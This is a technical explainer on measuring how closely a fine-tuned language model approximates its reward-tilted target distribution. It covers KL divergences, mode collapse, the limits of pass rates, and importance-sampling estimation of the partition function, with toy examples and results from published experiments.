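# Measuring how closely a trained language model approximates a reward-tilted target

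## The reward-tilted target and what can be computed about it

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. Developers usually build one by training a network to predict a very large body of text, then training it further so that its outputs score well on some measure of quality, such as an automatic check of correctness or a model of human preferences. Much of this further training has a specific target distribution, whether or not the developers write it down. In the target, each text's probability is its probability before the further training, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score and rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) calls this the "reward-tilted distribution". It is hard to check how closely a trained model approximates this target because nobody can normally compute the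 target's probabilities exactly or draw texts from it directly.

### Language models as distributions over whole texts

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and draws one. It stops when it draws a special end-of-sequence token. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities at the steps, as Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, set out:

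a(x) = a(x₁) · a(x₂ | x₁) · a(x₃ | x₁x₂) · …

Models of this type are called autoregressive. As Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, such a model is both a sampler, which produces texts, and a distribution, which gives the probability of any text. Many distributions can't be used in both ways, and the target is usually one of them.

### The base model, the reward and the target

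Call the language model before tilting the base model, a. A reward function r gives each finished text x a number, and a temperature β, greater than zero, sets how much that number counts. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, combine them into

P(x) = a(x) · e^{r(x)/β}

This is the unnormalized target. Computing it for a given text takes little compute, since it only requires running the base model over the text, scoring the text, and multiplying. The values of P do not sum to one over all texts, so they are not probabilities. Dividing by their sum, the partition function Z, gives the reward-tilted target, p(x) = P(x)/Z. An extra point of reward multiplies a text's probability, relative to the others, by e^{1/β}, so a smaller β means a stronger tilt.

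Each prompt has its own a, p and Z, though the notation below omits the prompt. Z equals the average of e^{r(x)/β} over texts drawn from the base model, so it is larger for prompts that the base model already answers well.

As a toy example, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. The first two have reward 0 and the last two have reward 1. Let β be about 0.72, so that e^{1/β} = 4.

| Response | Base model a | e^{r/β} | P | Target p | Trained model π |
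|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 1.6 | 1 | 1 |

The trained model π matches the target on the first two responses. It puts nearly all the rest of its probability on the third, so the fourth appears in one of a hundred samples when it should appear in a quarter of them. Mode dropping means giving almost no probability to a group of texts that are likely under the target.

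### Divergence in two directions

The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the target and the trained model it is

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x)/π(x) )

with natural logarithms here. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If p gives some text a positive probability and π gives it zero, the divergence is infinite, a case that Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, write into the definition.

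KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The forward KL, KL(p‖π), averages over texts from the target and grows large when the trained model gives little probability to texts that are likely under the target. The reverse KL, KL(π‖p), averages over the trained model's own texts and grows large when the model produces texts that are unlikely under the target. In the toy case, the underweighted fourth response adds 0.25 · log 25, about 0.80, to the forward KL. It contributes only about −0.03 to the reverse KL, though the reverse KL still reflects the model's excess probability on the third response.

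KL(π‖a), the KL divergence from the base, measures how far training has moved the model, not how far the model is from the target. In the example, the target's KL divergence from the base is 0.22, so a model with KL(π‖a) = 0 has not reached the target. The total variation distance is a symmetric alternative to KL divergence. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (disjoint). For π and p it is 0.24. Pinsker's inequality bounds it above by the square root of half the KL divergence in either direction, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance.

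### Filters as a limiting case

Sometimes a text can only pass or fail, as when a proof is checked for correctness. The target then replaces the exponential factor with a filter b(x), equal to 1 for texts that pass and 0 for the rest, so that P(x) = a(x) · b(x). The target is the base model restricted to passing texts, and Z is the share of the base model's samples that pass.

Kim and colleagues show why this target is attractive. It has the smallest KL from the base model of any distribution that produces only passing texts, and it preserves the base model's odds among those texts. If the base model assigns 100 times as much probability to a sentence saying potatoes were first cultivated in South America as to one saying Africa, and both sentences pass, the ratio under the target is still 100. This makes precise the idea that a trained model should keep the base model's knowledge. The exponential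 tilt also preserves the odds among texts with equal reward. In the toy case π does not, since responses 3 and 4 are equally likely under the base model but have odds of 49 to 1 under π.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) proves that when the reward is a 0/1 verifier, the exponential tilt approaches the filter as β goes to 0. How fast it does so follows from a formula in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026), in which the tilt multiplies the odds of success by e^{1/β}. In the toy example, the base model's odds of success are 1 to 4 and the target's are even. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the target's odds to roughly 5,500 to 1.

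Whether the divergence reflects this convergence depends on the order in which the two targets are compared. With the filtered target first and the tilted one second, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a divergence of log(1 + (A₀/A₁)·e^{−1/β}), where A₁ is the base model's probability of passing and A₀ is its probability of failing. This shrinks to zero as β approaches zero. In the reverse order, the divergence is infinite for every positive β, because the tilted target always leaves a little probability on failing texts and the filtered target leaves none. The divergence in this order can therefore be infinite even when samples from the two targets are practically indistinguishable.

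### Why penalized reinforcement learning aims at this target

Reinforcement learning on a language model commonly maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖a)

where E_π is an average over texts sampled from π. Nothing in this formula mentions p. To see the connection, write out the reverse KL and substitute p(x) = a(x)·e^{r(x)/β}/Z:

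KL(π‖p) = E_π[log π(x) − log a(x) − r(x)/β] + log Z
= KL(π‖a) − E_π[r(x)]/β + log Z

Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖p)

Z does not depend on π, so any change to π that raises J lowers the reverse KL by a proportional amount, and the best possible π is p. Korbak and colleagues proved this equivalence in 2022, noting that earlier work had mentioned the optimum without deriving it. Recent papers such as *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) restate the equivalence in a few lines.

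This holds in the toy example. The average reward of π divided by β is 0.69 and the KL from the base is 0.52, so the objective is 0.17. The target's objective is log 1.6, or 0.47, and the difference of 0.30 is the reverse KL. A rise in J during training therefore means the reverse KL is falling, but a developer can't tell how far it still has to fall without knowing log Z.

### Which training methods the target can judge

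Some recipes for reinforcement learning with a verifier set β to 0, which drops the penalty, as Kruszewski and colleagues note. Any distribution over correct answers then maximizes the objective, even one that always gives the same answer, so the objective no longer singles out a target. In practice the outcome is less arbitrary, because each update starts from the current model. *RL's Razor* (2025) analyses policy-gradient training on a 0/1 reward as alternately filtering the current model's distribution and fitting the network to the result. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, likewise treat the target as dependent on the current model, and argue that sampling noise makes it drift and lose diversity over many updates. An evaluator can still compare such a model with the filtered version of the original base model, but that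 standard is the evaluator's choice, since the training objective does not supply one.

In explicit distribution matching, the developer first writes down P and then trains π to reduce a divergence to p, often the forward KL. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of this approach. The approach also allows targets that no score on single texts can express, such as a requirement that half of all generated texts mention women.

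Feedback can enter even earlier, during pretraining. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small models from scratch under several objectives, one of which weights each segment of training text by e^{R/β}, where R is the segment's reward. This objective tilts the distribution of the training text itself. Nobody can compute a sentence's probability under that distribution, so a separately trained model has to stand in for the base. They used GPT-3 as an outside reference, drawing 4,096 texts of at most 64 tokens from it and averaging the difference in log-probability between GPT-3 and the model under test. They caution that this measure favours models trained the way GPT-3 was. It also measures distance from an untilted reference, so it resembles a KL from the base more than a distance to the target.

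### What is available and what is missing

For a model trained by any of these methods, an evaluator with full access can sample from a and π, compute the probability of any text under either, and score any text with r. The evaluator can therefore compute P(x) for any text, as well as the ratio of two target probabilities, since Z cancels. The evaluator does not know Z and usually cannot sample from p.

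Computing Z by summing over every possible text is infeasible. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, so the sum would have about 10^188 terms. There is no general shortcut either. Pachet and Roy prove that computing Z exactly is intractable in the worst case, even when the filter only requires the text to be exactly L tokens long. Their construction is a model that writes a random true/false assignment for a logical formula, then stops if the assignment satisfies the formula and writes one more token if it doesn't. The probability of the shorter length is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing it exactly would give the number of solutions, and counting solutions is believed to be even harder than finding one.

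*On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions in Energy-Based Sequence Models* (Lin and McCarthy, 2022) shows that no algorithm can even approximate the partition function reliably for arbitrary scoring functions. But when the target is a proper base model tilted by a bounded reward, the partition function Z can be estimated by averaging e^{r/β} over samples from the base model. Z lies between the smallest and largest values of e^{r/β}, and the average converges to it, though perhaps slowly.

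When the reward is a filter, one can also, in principle, draw exact samples from p by sampling from the base model and discarding failures. The number of samples needed depends on how often the base model passes. In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, where the text had to contain a given word, the base model passed 0.23% of the time, so about a million samples yielded some 2,300 that passed.

### Why the distance is rarely zero

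Training cannot make an ordinary language model π match a filtered target p exactly. The model's final layer, a softmax, gives every token a probability above zero, so the fine-tuned model can still produce failing texts that the base model could write. The reverse KL to the filtered target is therefore infinite, however good the model is.

Masking forbidden tokens removes the failures but creates a different error. Suppose the filter bans the word "malaria". The target makes openings about mosquitoes less likely because they tend to lead to the word, while a mask acts only when the word is about to appear. Requiring a word causes a similar error. Kim and colleagues built a sampler that forced "amazing" into the last position of a 30-token text if it had not appeared by then. Every text contained the word, but the forward KL from the target to the sampler was 6.06.

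They also prove a general result that assumes P ≠ NP, the widely held conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Under this assumption, there are a base model and a filter, both computable in time polynomial in the length of the text, whose filtered target is not equal to any autoregressive model with polynomial-time next-token probabilities. In the proof, the base model writes a logical formula followed by a candidate assignment, and the filter accepts the text if the assignment satisfies the formula. Under the target, a formula has positive probability as an opening only if some assignment satisfies it. If an autoregressive model equaled the target, multiplying its next-token probabilities would give the probability of that opening, and a positive value would mean that the formula is satisfiable. This would be a polynomial-time algorithm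 for satisfiability, which cannot exist if P ≠ NP.

The same construction works for the exponential tilt. Every formula then keeps some probability, but the ratio of target to base probability is lowest for exactly the unsatisfiable formulas, so exact next-token probabilities would still reveal whether a formula is satisfiable. However, the differences in this ratio may be extremely small, so the argument rules out matching the target exactly but not approximating it closely.

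*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2020), on which the theorem builds, found distributions whose unnormalized probabilities are easy to compute but whose next-token probabilities are not, whatever parameters of reasonable size the model has. The theorem is a worst-case result and has easy exceptions. For example, if the filter only requires a certain opening, the model can start from that opening and continue as usual.

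The theorem also does not give the size of the gap for a particular base model and filter, which can be very large. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers texts that state a number and then its two prime factors. A program can pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that writes left to right must produce the product first and then factor it. If factoring is hard, the total variation distance for long enough numbers is at least 0.99. Arnon and colleagues characterize which distributions an efficient token-by-token sampler can approximate to within a small forward KL. For the other distributions, no training method can produce an efficient sampler that gets this close. A measured distance to p may therefore combine the effects of unfinished training and a limit of the architecture, which cannot be separated using the distance alone.

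## Why a reward score alone does not show that the target was reached

Average reward is the least compute-intensive check on a trained model. An evaluator samples texts from the model, scores them and takes the mean, which doesn't require Z. Common reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO and GRPO also work with this quantity. *DISA* (2026) points out that they optimize reward without setting up the reward-tilted distribution as an explicit target; a KL penalty still makes it the implicit one. However, very different distributions can have the same average reward.

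### Equal rewards, unequal distances

In the four-response example, π and p both put half their probability on the responses with reward 1, so both have an expected reward of 0.5, or 0.693 in units of β. But the two distributions differ, with a reverse KL of 0.298 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) and a forward KL of 0.636 nats. The untrained base model has an expected reward of only 0.2, but it is closer to the target than π in both directions, with a reverse KL of 0.193 nats and a forward KL of 0.223 nats. Choosing the model whose expected reward best matches the target's would therefore select π, the worse approximation.

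The size of the miss follows from the earlier formula for the reverse KL. Write the formula out once for π and once for p, whose divergence from itself is zero, and subtract. If the two expected rewards are equal, the reward terms and log Z cancel:

KL(π‖p) = KL(π‖a) − KL(p‖a)

In the example, the reverse KL is 0.521 − 0.223 = 0.298, which is exactly how much further the trained model has moved from the base than its reward required. Since a KL divergence is never negative, p is the closest distribution to the base among all those with the same expected reward as p. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves this for any bounded reward.

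### The right reward is not the highest one

In the same example, a model that always gives the third response has a reward of 1, or 1.386 in units of β, twice the target's value. Its forward KL is infinite because it never gives the other three responses, which make up three quarters of the target. The penalized objective J does fall, from 0.28 for the untrained base model to 1.386 − log 10, or −0.92, in units of β. A developer who plotted only the reward would see a large improvement.

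*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result about human language. If every answer has nonzero probability in human writing, and a model always gives the answer the reward ranks highest, then the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model is infinite. A real model's softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the divergence would be finite but could be very large.

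A reward clearly above the target's is therefore evidence of a miss, as is one clearly below it. An evaluator needs to know the target's reward to use this test, and that reward varies with the prompt. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calculates the β at which 90% of the target's samples pass. It is about 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. If the base model already passes 90% of the time, no tilt is needed.

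Averaging over prompts can also hide errors. The β in the four-response example multiplies the odds of passing by 4, so the target pass rate is 50% on a prompt where the base model passes 20% of the time, and 94% on a prompt where it passes 80% of the time. A model that passed 94% of the time on the first prompt and 50% on the second would have the correct average, 72%, but would be far from the target on both prompts.

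When the target is defined by a filter, all of its outputs pass, so no model can score higher than the target. Even a perfect score doesn't show how a model divides its probability among passing texts. If a model collapses onto one passing response, the training process must be the cause, because an objective without a penalty gives that outcome no higher value than any other division among passing texts.

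### What a pass rate leaves out

For a filtered target, the forward KL splits into two parts:

KL(p‖π) = −log(pass rate of π) + KL(p‖π₊)

Here π₊ is the trained model π restricted to passing texts and rescaled. The pass rate determines the first term but gives no information about the second, the shape error, which measures how badly π divides its probability among the texts that pass.

Kruszewski and colleagues prove a version of this formula for a whole family of divergences. In their example, two correct answers are equally likely under the target, and two models each pass 90% of the time, so the pass-rate term is 0.11 for both. The first model gives the correct answers 80% and 10% of the time and has a forward KL of 0.57. The second gives them 1% and 89% of the time and has a forward KL of 1.67. The base model passes only 66% of the time, but its forward KL is 0.42, lower than either.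 Its shape error is zero because restricting the base model to passing texts gives the target.

Training can raise the pass rate and the shape error at the same time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows this on a problem small enough to compute exactly. Each text is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, so there are 27 possible texts. A text passes if its first and last tokens match. The base model passes about 35% of the time. The trained model picks the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot represent the filtered target.

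Repeating gradient ascent on the penalized objective with smaller and smaller β raised the pass rate to almost 1, but it also raised the forward KL to the filtered target to about 6.3. A model of the same form, fitted by minimizing the forward KL, reached a forward KL of about 1.0 but passed only 39% of the time. At β = 0.2, the model trained on the penalized objective put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that each repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them.

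This happens because a smaller β gives the pass rate more weight relative to the KL divergence from the base model. The same paper compares two fixed models on a problem with five responses. One passes 93% of the time and has a total variation distance of 0.07 from the filtered target, while the other passes 98% of the time and has a distance of 0.54. Once β is below about 0.064, the 98% model scores higher on the penalized objective. In the 27-sequence problem, gradient ascent from the base model collapsed at small β even when the trained model could represent the target. The collapse was much less severe when training started from a solution for a moderate β.

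### The 2022 comparison on GPT-2

In 2022 Korbak and colleagues compared reward and divergence on GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter language model from 2019. In six of their ten tasks, every text had to meet a condition. Two tasks required a particular word ("amazing" or "WikiLeaks"), two required a word from a list on politics or science, and two required positive or negative sentiment according to a classifier. The other four tasks involved proportions, such as mentioning women in half of all texts, so only distribution-matching methods could attempt them.

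Four methods can be compared on the six tasks with a condition. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, maximized the pass rate with no penalty. A second method added a KL penalty for leaving the base model. GDC and GDC++ instead reduced the forward KL to the filtered target, and GDC++ also subtracted a baseline to make its gradient estimates less noisy.

The researchers tracked five metrics: the pass rate, the forward KL, the KL from the base, Distinct-n (which falls when a text repeats itself) and Self-BLEU (which rises when different samples resemble each other). REINFORCE quickly reached high pass rates, while its KL from the base grew and its samples became less diverse. These are the final results for the science word list:

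| Model | Pass rate | Forward KL | KL from the base | Distinct-1 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 2.79 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| REINFORCE | 1.00 | 140.02 | 66.68 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| KL-penalized | 1.00 | 6.1 | 5.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| GDC | 0.52 | 2.27 | 2.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GDC++ | 0.54 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

REINFORCE and the KL-penalized method both have a perfect pass rate, but their forward KLs are 140 and 6.1. The untrained base model has by far the lowest pass rate, yet it is closer to the target than either. By the formula above, failing texts account for about 0.62 of GDC++'s forward KL of 1.78. Nearly all of the KL-penalized model's forward KL is shape error, which the pass rate does not measure.

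The pattern is similar on the other tasks, excluding "WikiLeaks", where one of the figures is impossible. The KL-penalized model ended with a higher forward KL than the base model on four of the remaining five tasks. The exception was "amazing", where its forward KL was 4.56 and the base model's was 6.02. GDC++ ended with a lower forward KL than the base model on all five, though its pass rates were only between 0.49 and 0.69.

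The comparison favours GDC and GDC++ in one respect, because they train to minimize the forward KL to the filtered target, while the KL-penalized method minimizes the reverse KL to a tilted target. But that difference does not explain the whole result. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with a 0/1 reward, a tilted target's KL from the base cannot exceed minus the logarithm of the base model's pass rate, for any β. For the science list this limit is about 2.8 nats, and the KL-penalized model's KL from the base was 5.88 nats. If that model's pass rate was exactly 1, its reverse KL to every tilted target was at least 3.1 nats.

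Much of this distance may come from a setting rather than from the method. The hyperparameters for the KL-penalized runs include a target KL of 6.0, and on all six tasks the final KL from the base model was within 0.12 of that target, whether or not the task required so large a change.

The forward KLs are estimates, and Korbak and colleagues reported no error bars. One of these estimates is impossible. The KL-penalized model has a reported forward KL of 0.00 on "WikiLeaks", but its pass rate of 0.68 implies a forward KL of at least 0.39. The contrast between REINFORCE and the KL-penalized method does not depend on these estimates, because the KL from the base can be computed without Z and separates the two models just as clearly.

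### A later experiment on a larger model

Kruszewski and colleagues published the closest later experiment in December 2025. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in the formal language Lean, on about 10,000 solvable problems. They then sampled 256 proofs for each of 200 unseen problems. Their distribution-matching method has a parameter α, which moves the training divergence from the forward KL (α = 0) towards the reverse KL (α = 1). The last column below is the entropy of the lemmas used in the proofs, which is higher when the lemmas are more varied.

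| Model | Proofs that pass | Problems solved at least once | Lemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| Matching, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| Matching, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 3.16 |

GRPO without a penalty and distribution matching with α = 0.96 have almost the same average reward, but the matching model solved ten more problems. Some of that gap may be noise, since the model trained with α = 0.97 solved only 81.5%. The methods differ more consistently in lemma entropy, which is 2.85 for α = 0.97 and 2.60 for GRPO. On one problem examined more closely, GRPO produced sixteen identical proofs.

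None of these metrics is a divergence to the target, but the number of problems solved shows that unpenalized GRPO did not reach it. The filtered target passes every time on any problem that the base model can solve at all. The base model solved 173 of the 200 problems and GRPO solved 162, so GRPO failed all 256 attempts on at least 11 problems where the filtered target would never have failed. The average reward still rose by 15 points, because GRPO became more reliable on many other problems.

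### Whether closeness to the base model is a goal

These misses matter only if the target is worth reaching. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that fine-tuning a language model means approximating a target distribution fixed in advance. The base model is the prior, the reward provides the evidence, and the target is the posterior. On this view, a model that always writes the highest-scoring text has failed, even if that text really is the best one, because a language model should represent a range of texts and not only choose an action.

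The objection is that if one text is the best, there is no reason to want the others. A developer who needs ten different answers can design the reward to produce them, for instance by lowering the score of an answer that resembles earlier ones. There is no particular reason to use web text as the source of variety. On this view, the KL penalty is only a training aid that keeps the model exploring and slows its drift towards texts that an imperfect reward scores wrongly. The objection is strongest for AI agents, whose outputs are decisions.

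*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objectors some technical support. Its method divides each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing that outcome, which trains the model to produce outcomes with probability proportional to their reward. The KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse, and developers need it only if they want to keep the model close to the base model.

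But a model can produce varied text and still lose what the base model had learned. In the earlier potato example, a model that wrote each sentence with probability proportional to its reward would write the true and the false sentence equally often, while the target keeps the base model's odds of 100 to 1. To do without the base model, a developer would need a reward that captured everything the base model had learned about which texts are plausible. That is especially hard where human judges cannot reliably recognize a true answer. However, the target can also keep the base model's errors. If the false sentence were more likely under the base model and the reward didn't distinguish the two, it would be more likely under the target too.

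Which side is right depends on how much the reward covers and how people use the samples. A Lean verifier determines whether a proof is correct, and someone who needs one proof loses nothing if the model always gives the same one. The objection holds in that case, and closeness to the base model is useful only if it helps find a proof, for example on hard theorems that take many different attempts. If the reward scores politeness and the model has to answer factual questions, the facts come from the base model and losing them does real harm. Closeness also matters when people treat the model's probabilities as its confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that a model trained to concentrate on single correct responses makes over-confident mistakes when the questions differ from those in training.

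## Estimating the partition function by importance sampling

In the four-response example, Z can be computed by adding four terms. For a real language model, an evaluator has to estimate Z from samples, and any error in log Z causes an equal error in a reverse KL computed from it. The usual method is importance sampling, which draws texts from one distribution and reweights them to estimate quantities under another.

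### The partition function as an average weight

Take any distribution q that an evaluator can sample from and whose probabilities the evaluator can compute. This is the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) inside the sum gives

Z = Σ P(x) = Σ q(x) · P(x)/q(x) = E_q[ P(x)/q(x) ]

The ratio w(x) = P(x)/q(x) is the importance weight of x. To estimate Z, the evaluator draws N texts from q and averages their weights. The expected value of this average is Z for any N, provided that q(x) > 0 whenever P(x) > 0. If q never produces some of the texts for which P is positive, the estimate omits their contribution to Z, however large N is.

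This condition rules out some common ways of generating text. Top-p sampling, for example, discards the least likely tokens at each step, so any text containing one of them has probability zero. For this reason, *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022) used plain sampling from the full next-token distribution for every KL divergence estimate.

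An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in most runs. If q were the target itself, every weight would equal Z and one sample would be enough. The further q is from the target, the more the weights vary. Their relative variance (the variance divided by the squared mean) is the chi-squared divergence of the target from the proposal:

χ²(p‖q) = E_q[ ( p(x)/q(x) − 1 )² ]

The relative standard error of the estimate is √(χ²/N). χ² also determines the effective sample size, N/(1 + χ²), the number of equally weighted samples equivalent to the N weighted ones.

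### Sampling from the base model or from the trained model

An evaluator usually has two proposals available. The first is the base model, whose samples have weight e^{r(x)/β}. If the reward is bounded, so are the weights, but with a strong tilt the bound is too large to be much help. For rewards between 0 and 1 it is e^{1/β}, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The practical difficulty is that the base model may rarely produce high-reward text. For a filter with pass rate s, the weights are 0 or 1 and their relative variance is (1 − s)/s. At the 0.23% pass rate in Kim and colleagues' experiment with a required word, a relative standard error of 10% requires about 43,000 samples.

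When samples come from the trained model π, each sample x has weight P(x)/π(x). If training succeeded, π is close to the target p and the weights are nearly constant, so a few samples give an accurate estimate of Z. If training made the model drop a mode, π(x) is tiny for some texts that have substantial probability under p, and their weights can be arbitrarily large. The table compares the two proposals in the four-response example.

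| | Base model a | Trained model π |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of responses 1 to 4 | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 1.6, 1.6, 0.82, 40 |
| Average weight (Z) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| χ² of the target from the proposal | 0.56 | 5.88 |
| Relative standard error, 50 samples | 11% | 34% |
| Effective sample size, 50 samples | 32 | 7.3 |
| Chance that 50 samples miss response 4 | 0.5% | 61% |

The base model is the better proposal here, because π gives the fourth response a probability of only 1%.

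### How a missed response hides itself

The figures in the table use the exact probabilities. An evaluator with 50 samples has only the weights of the responses that were drawn, and in 61% of runs the fourth response is not among them. The remaining weights are 1.6 and 0.82, so the estimate of Z centres on 1.21, when the true value is 1.6. These weights look very even, and the effective sample size computed from them, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 91% of the 50 samples, when the true figure is 15%. The apparent standard error is about 0.06, which puts the true Z about seven standard errors from the estimate. A reverse KL computed from the same samples would be about 0.06 nats, when the true value is 0.30.

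When the fourth response turns up once, the estimate jumps to about 2.0 and the effective sample size falls from 45 to about 6. The estimator can be unbiased even though most runs give too low a value, because these runs and the rarer ones where the response turns up more than once balance the low ones. A small effective sample size is a useful warning, but a large one is weak evidence that the estimate is good, especially when the trained model has dropped a mode, which is the failure the evaluator most wants to find.

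One check is to estimate Z from each model's samples separately. In the example, 50 base samples would typically give 1.6 with a standard error of 0.17, while samples from the trained model would give 1.21 with an apparent standard error of 0.06. The estimates differ by a little over two combined standard errors, which is enough to justify drawing more samples. Another safeguard is to draw half the samples from each model and weight them by P(x) divided by the average of a(x) and π(x), so that no weight can exceed 2e^{r(x)/β}. This reduces the fourth response's weight from 40 to 7.3, and 50 samples miss that response only 6% of the time. Neither precaution helps with texts that are rare under both models.

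### Why log Z comes out too low

Divergences depend on log Z, and taking the logarithm of an unbiased estimate of Z introduces a bias. Suppose Z is 1.6 and two runs give estimates of 0.8 and 2.4. The estimates average to the correct value, but their logarithms average 0.33, while log 1.6 is 0.47. Because the logarithm curves downwards, an underestimate of Z lowers the estimated log Z by more than an equal overestimate raises it. The expected value of the estimated log Z is therefore at most the true log Z, and sequential Monte Carlo methods can pair this lower bound with an upper bound.

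*DISA* derives an approximate bias of CV²/(2N), where CV² is the relative variance of the weights. In the example, the formula gives 0.006 nats for 50 base samples and 0.059 for 50 samples from π, where the exact figure is about 0.05. These figures are averages over many runs. In the 61% of runs that miss the fourth response, the estimate of log Z is typically too low by 0.28.

Estimating log Z by averaging the logarithms of the weights, instead of taking the logarithm of their average, gives a bias of exactly KL(q‖p), which does not shrink as N grows. When the samples come from the trained model, this bias is the reverse KL itself, so an evaluator who used this estimate would conclude that every model had reached its target.

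If no sample passes the filter, the estimate of Z is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant or setting a floor, so for hard prompts the reported log Z may reflect that constant or floor more than the model.

### How many samples are needed

*Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (Block and Shetty, 2026) shows that about χ²/ε² samples from a proposal are enough to estimate Z to within a factor of 1 ± ε, provided that χ², the chi-squared divergence of the target from the proposal, is finite. This result assumes nothing about the structure of the texts and agrees with the standard error above. Ignoring constant factors, a relative error of 10% in the example requires about 56 base samples or 590 samples from π.

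If all one knows is that KL(p‖q) is bounded, the number of samples that suffices is much larger, of order exp(c · KL/ε)/ε for a constant c, and Block and Shetty prove that some targets need this many. A target can place a share ε of its probability on texts that the proposal makes e^{KL/ε} times less likely. This adds about ε · KL/ε = KL to the divergence, which is as much as the bound allows. An estimate of Z that misses those texts is too low by a factor of about 1 − ε, and the proposal produces one of them only once in e^{KL/ε}/ε draws on average. With a KL of 0.5 nats and ε = 0.05, that is once in about 440,000 draws. Halving ε squares the exponential factor, whereas in the chi-squared case it only quadruples the sample size.

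When the proposal is the trained model, KL(p‖q) is the forward KL. So even a small forward KL does not guarantee that a moderate sample gives a good estimate of Z. A small total variation distance is an even weaker guarantee. At a distance of 0.05, up to 5% of the target's probability could lie on texts that have zero probability under the proposal, and no amount of sampling from the proposal would reveal them.

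Importance sampling gets harder as texts get longer because differences between the models add up over tokens. If the target and the proposal differ by an average of only 0.01 nats per token, the KL over 1,000 tokens is 10 nats. Block and Shetty credit Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis with the earlier result that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL, so 10 nats would require roughly e^{10}, or about 22,000, samples.

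Block and Shetty's most general result replaces these divergences with a quantity called coverage. Coverage at level M is the target's probability of drawing a text that is at least M times as likely under the target as under the proposal:

Cov_M(p‖q) = p( { x : p(x)/q(x) ≥ M } )

Despite the name, high coverage is bad, because it means that much of the target's probability is on responses the proposal rarely samples. In the example, π's ratios for the four responses are 1, 1, 0.51 and 25, so its coverage is 0.25 for every M above 1 up to 25, and zero for larger M. Integrated coverage is the area under this curve from 0 to M, which equals the average of p/q under the target, with the ratio capped at M.

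Let M be the smallest value at which integrated coverage divided by M is at most ε. About M/ε samples are enough, up to constants and a factor for the desired confidence. At ε = 0.1, this gives M ≈ 69 and about 690 samples for π, and M ≈ 16 and about 160 samples for the base model. Unlike the chi-squared rule, this rule gives a finite answer even when the weights have infinite variance. Block and Shetty prove that it is the best possible in the worst case, though a particular pair of models may need fewer samples.

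Their estimator, a median of means, splits the samples into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, so that one extreme weight cannot dominate. This protects against overestimates only if the groups are large enough. With 50 samples from π in five groups of ten, each group misses the fourth response 90% of the time, and the median is near 1.21 in about 99% of runs.

### Why sampling is easier than estimating Z

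An evaluator may want texts from the target more than the value of Z. Block and Shetty show that producing a text takes fewer draws than estimating Z. To produce one text from a distribution within total variation distance ε of the target, about M · log(1/ε) draws from the proposal are enough, where M is a level at which coverage has fallen to roughly ε. The procedure picks one of the draws by comparing their weights, so Z cancels.

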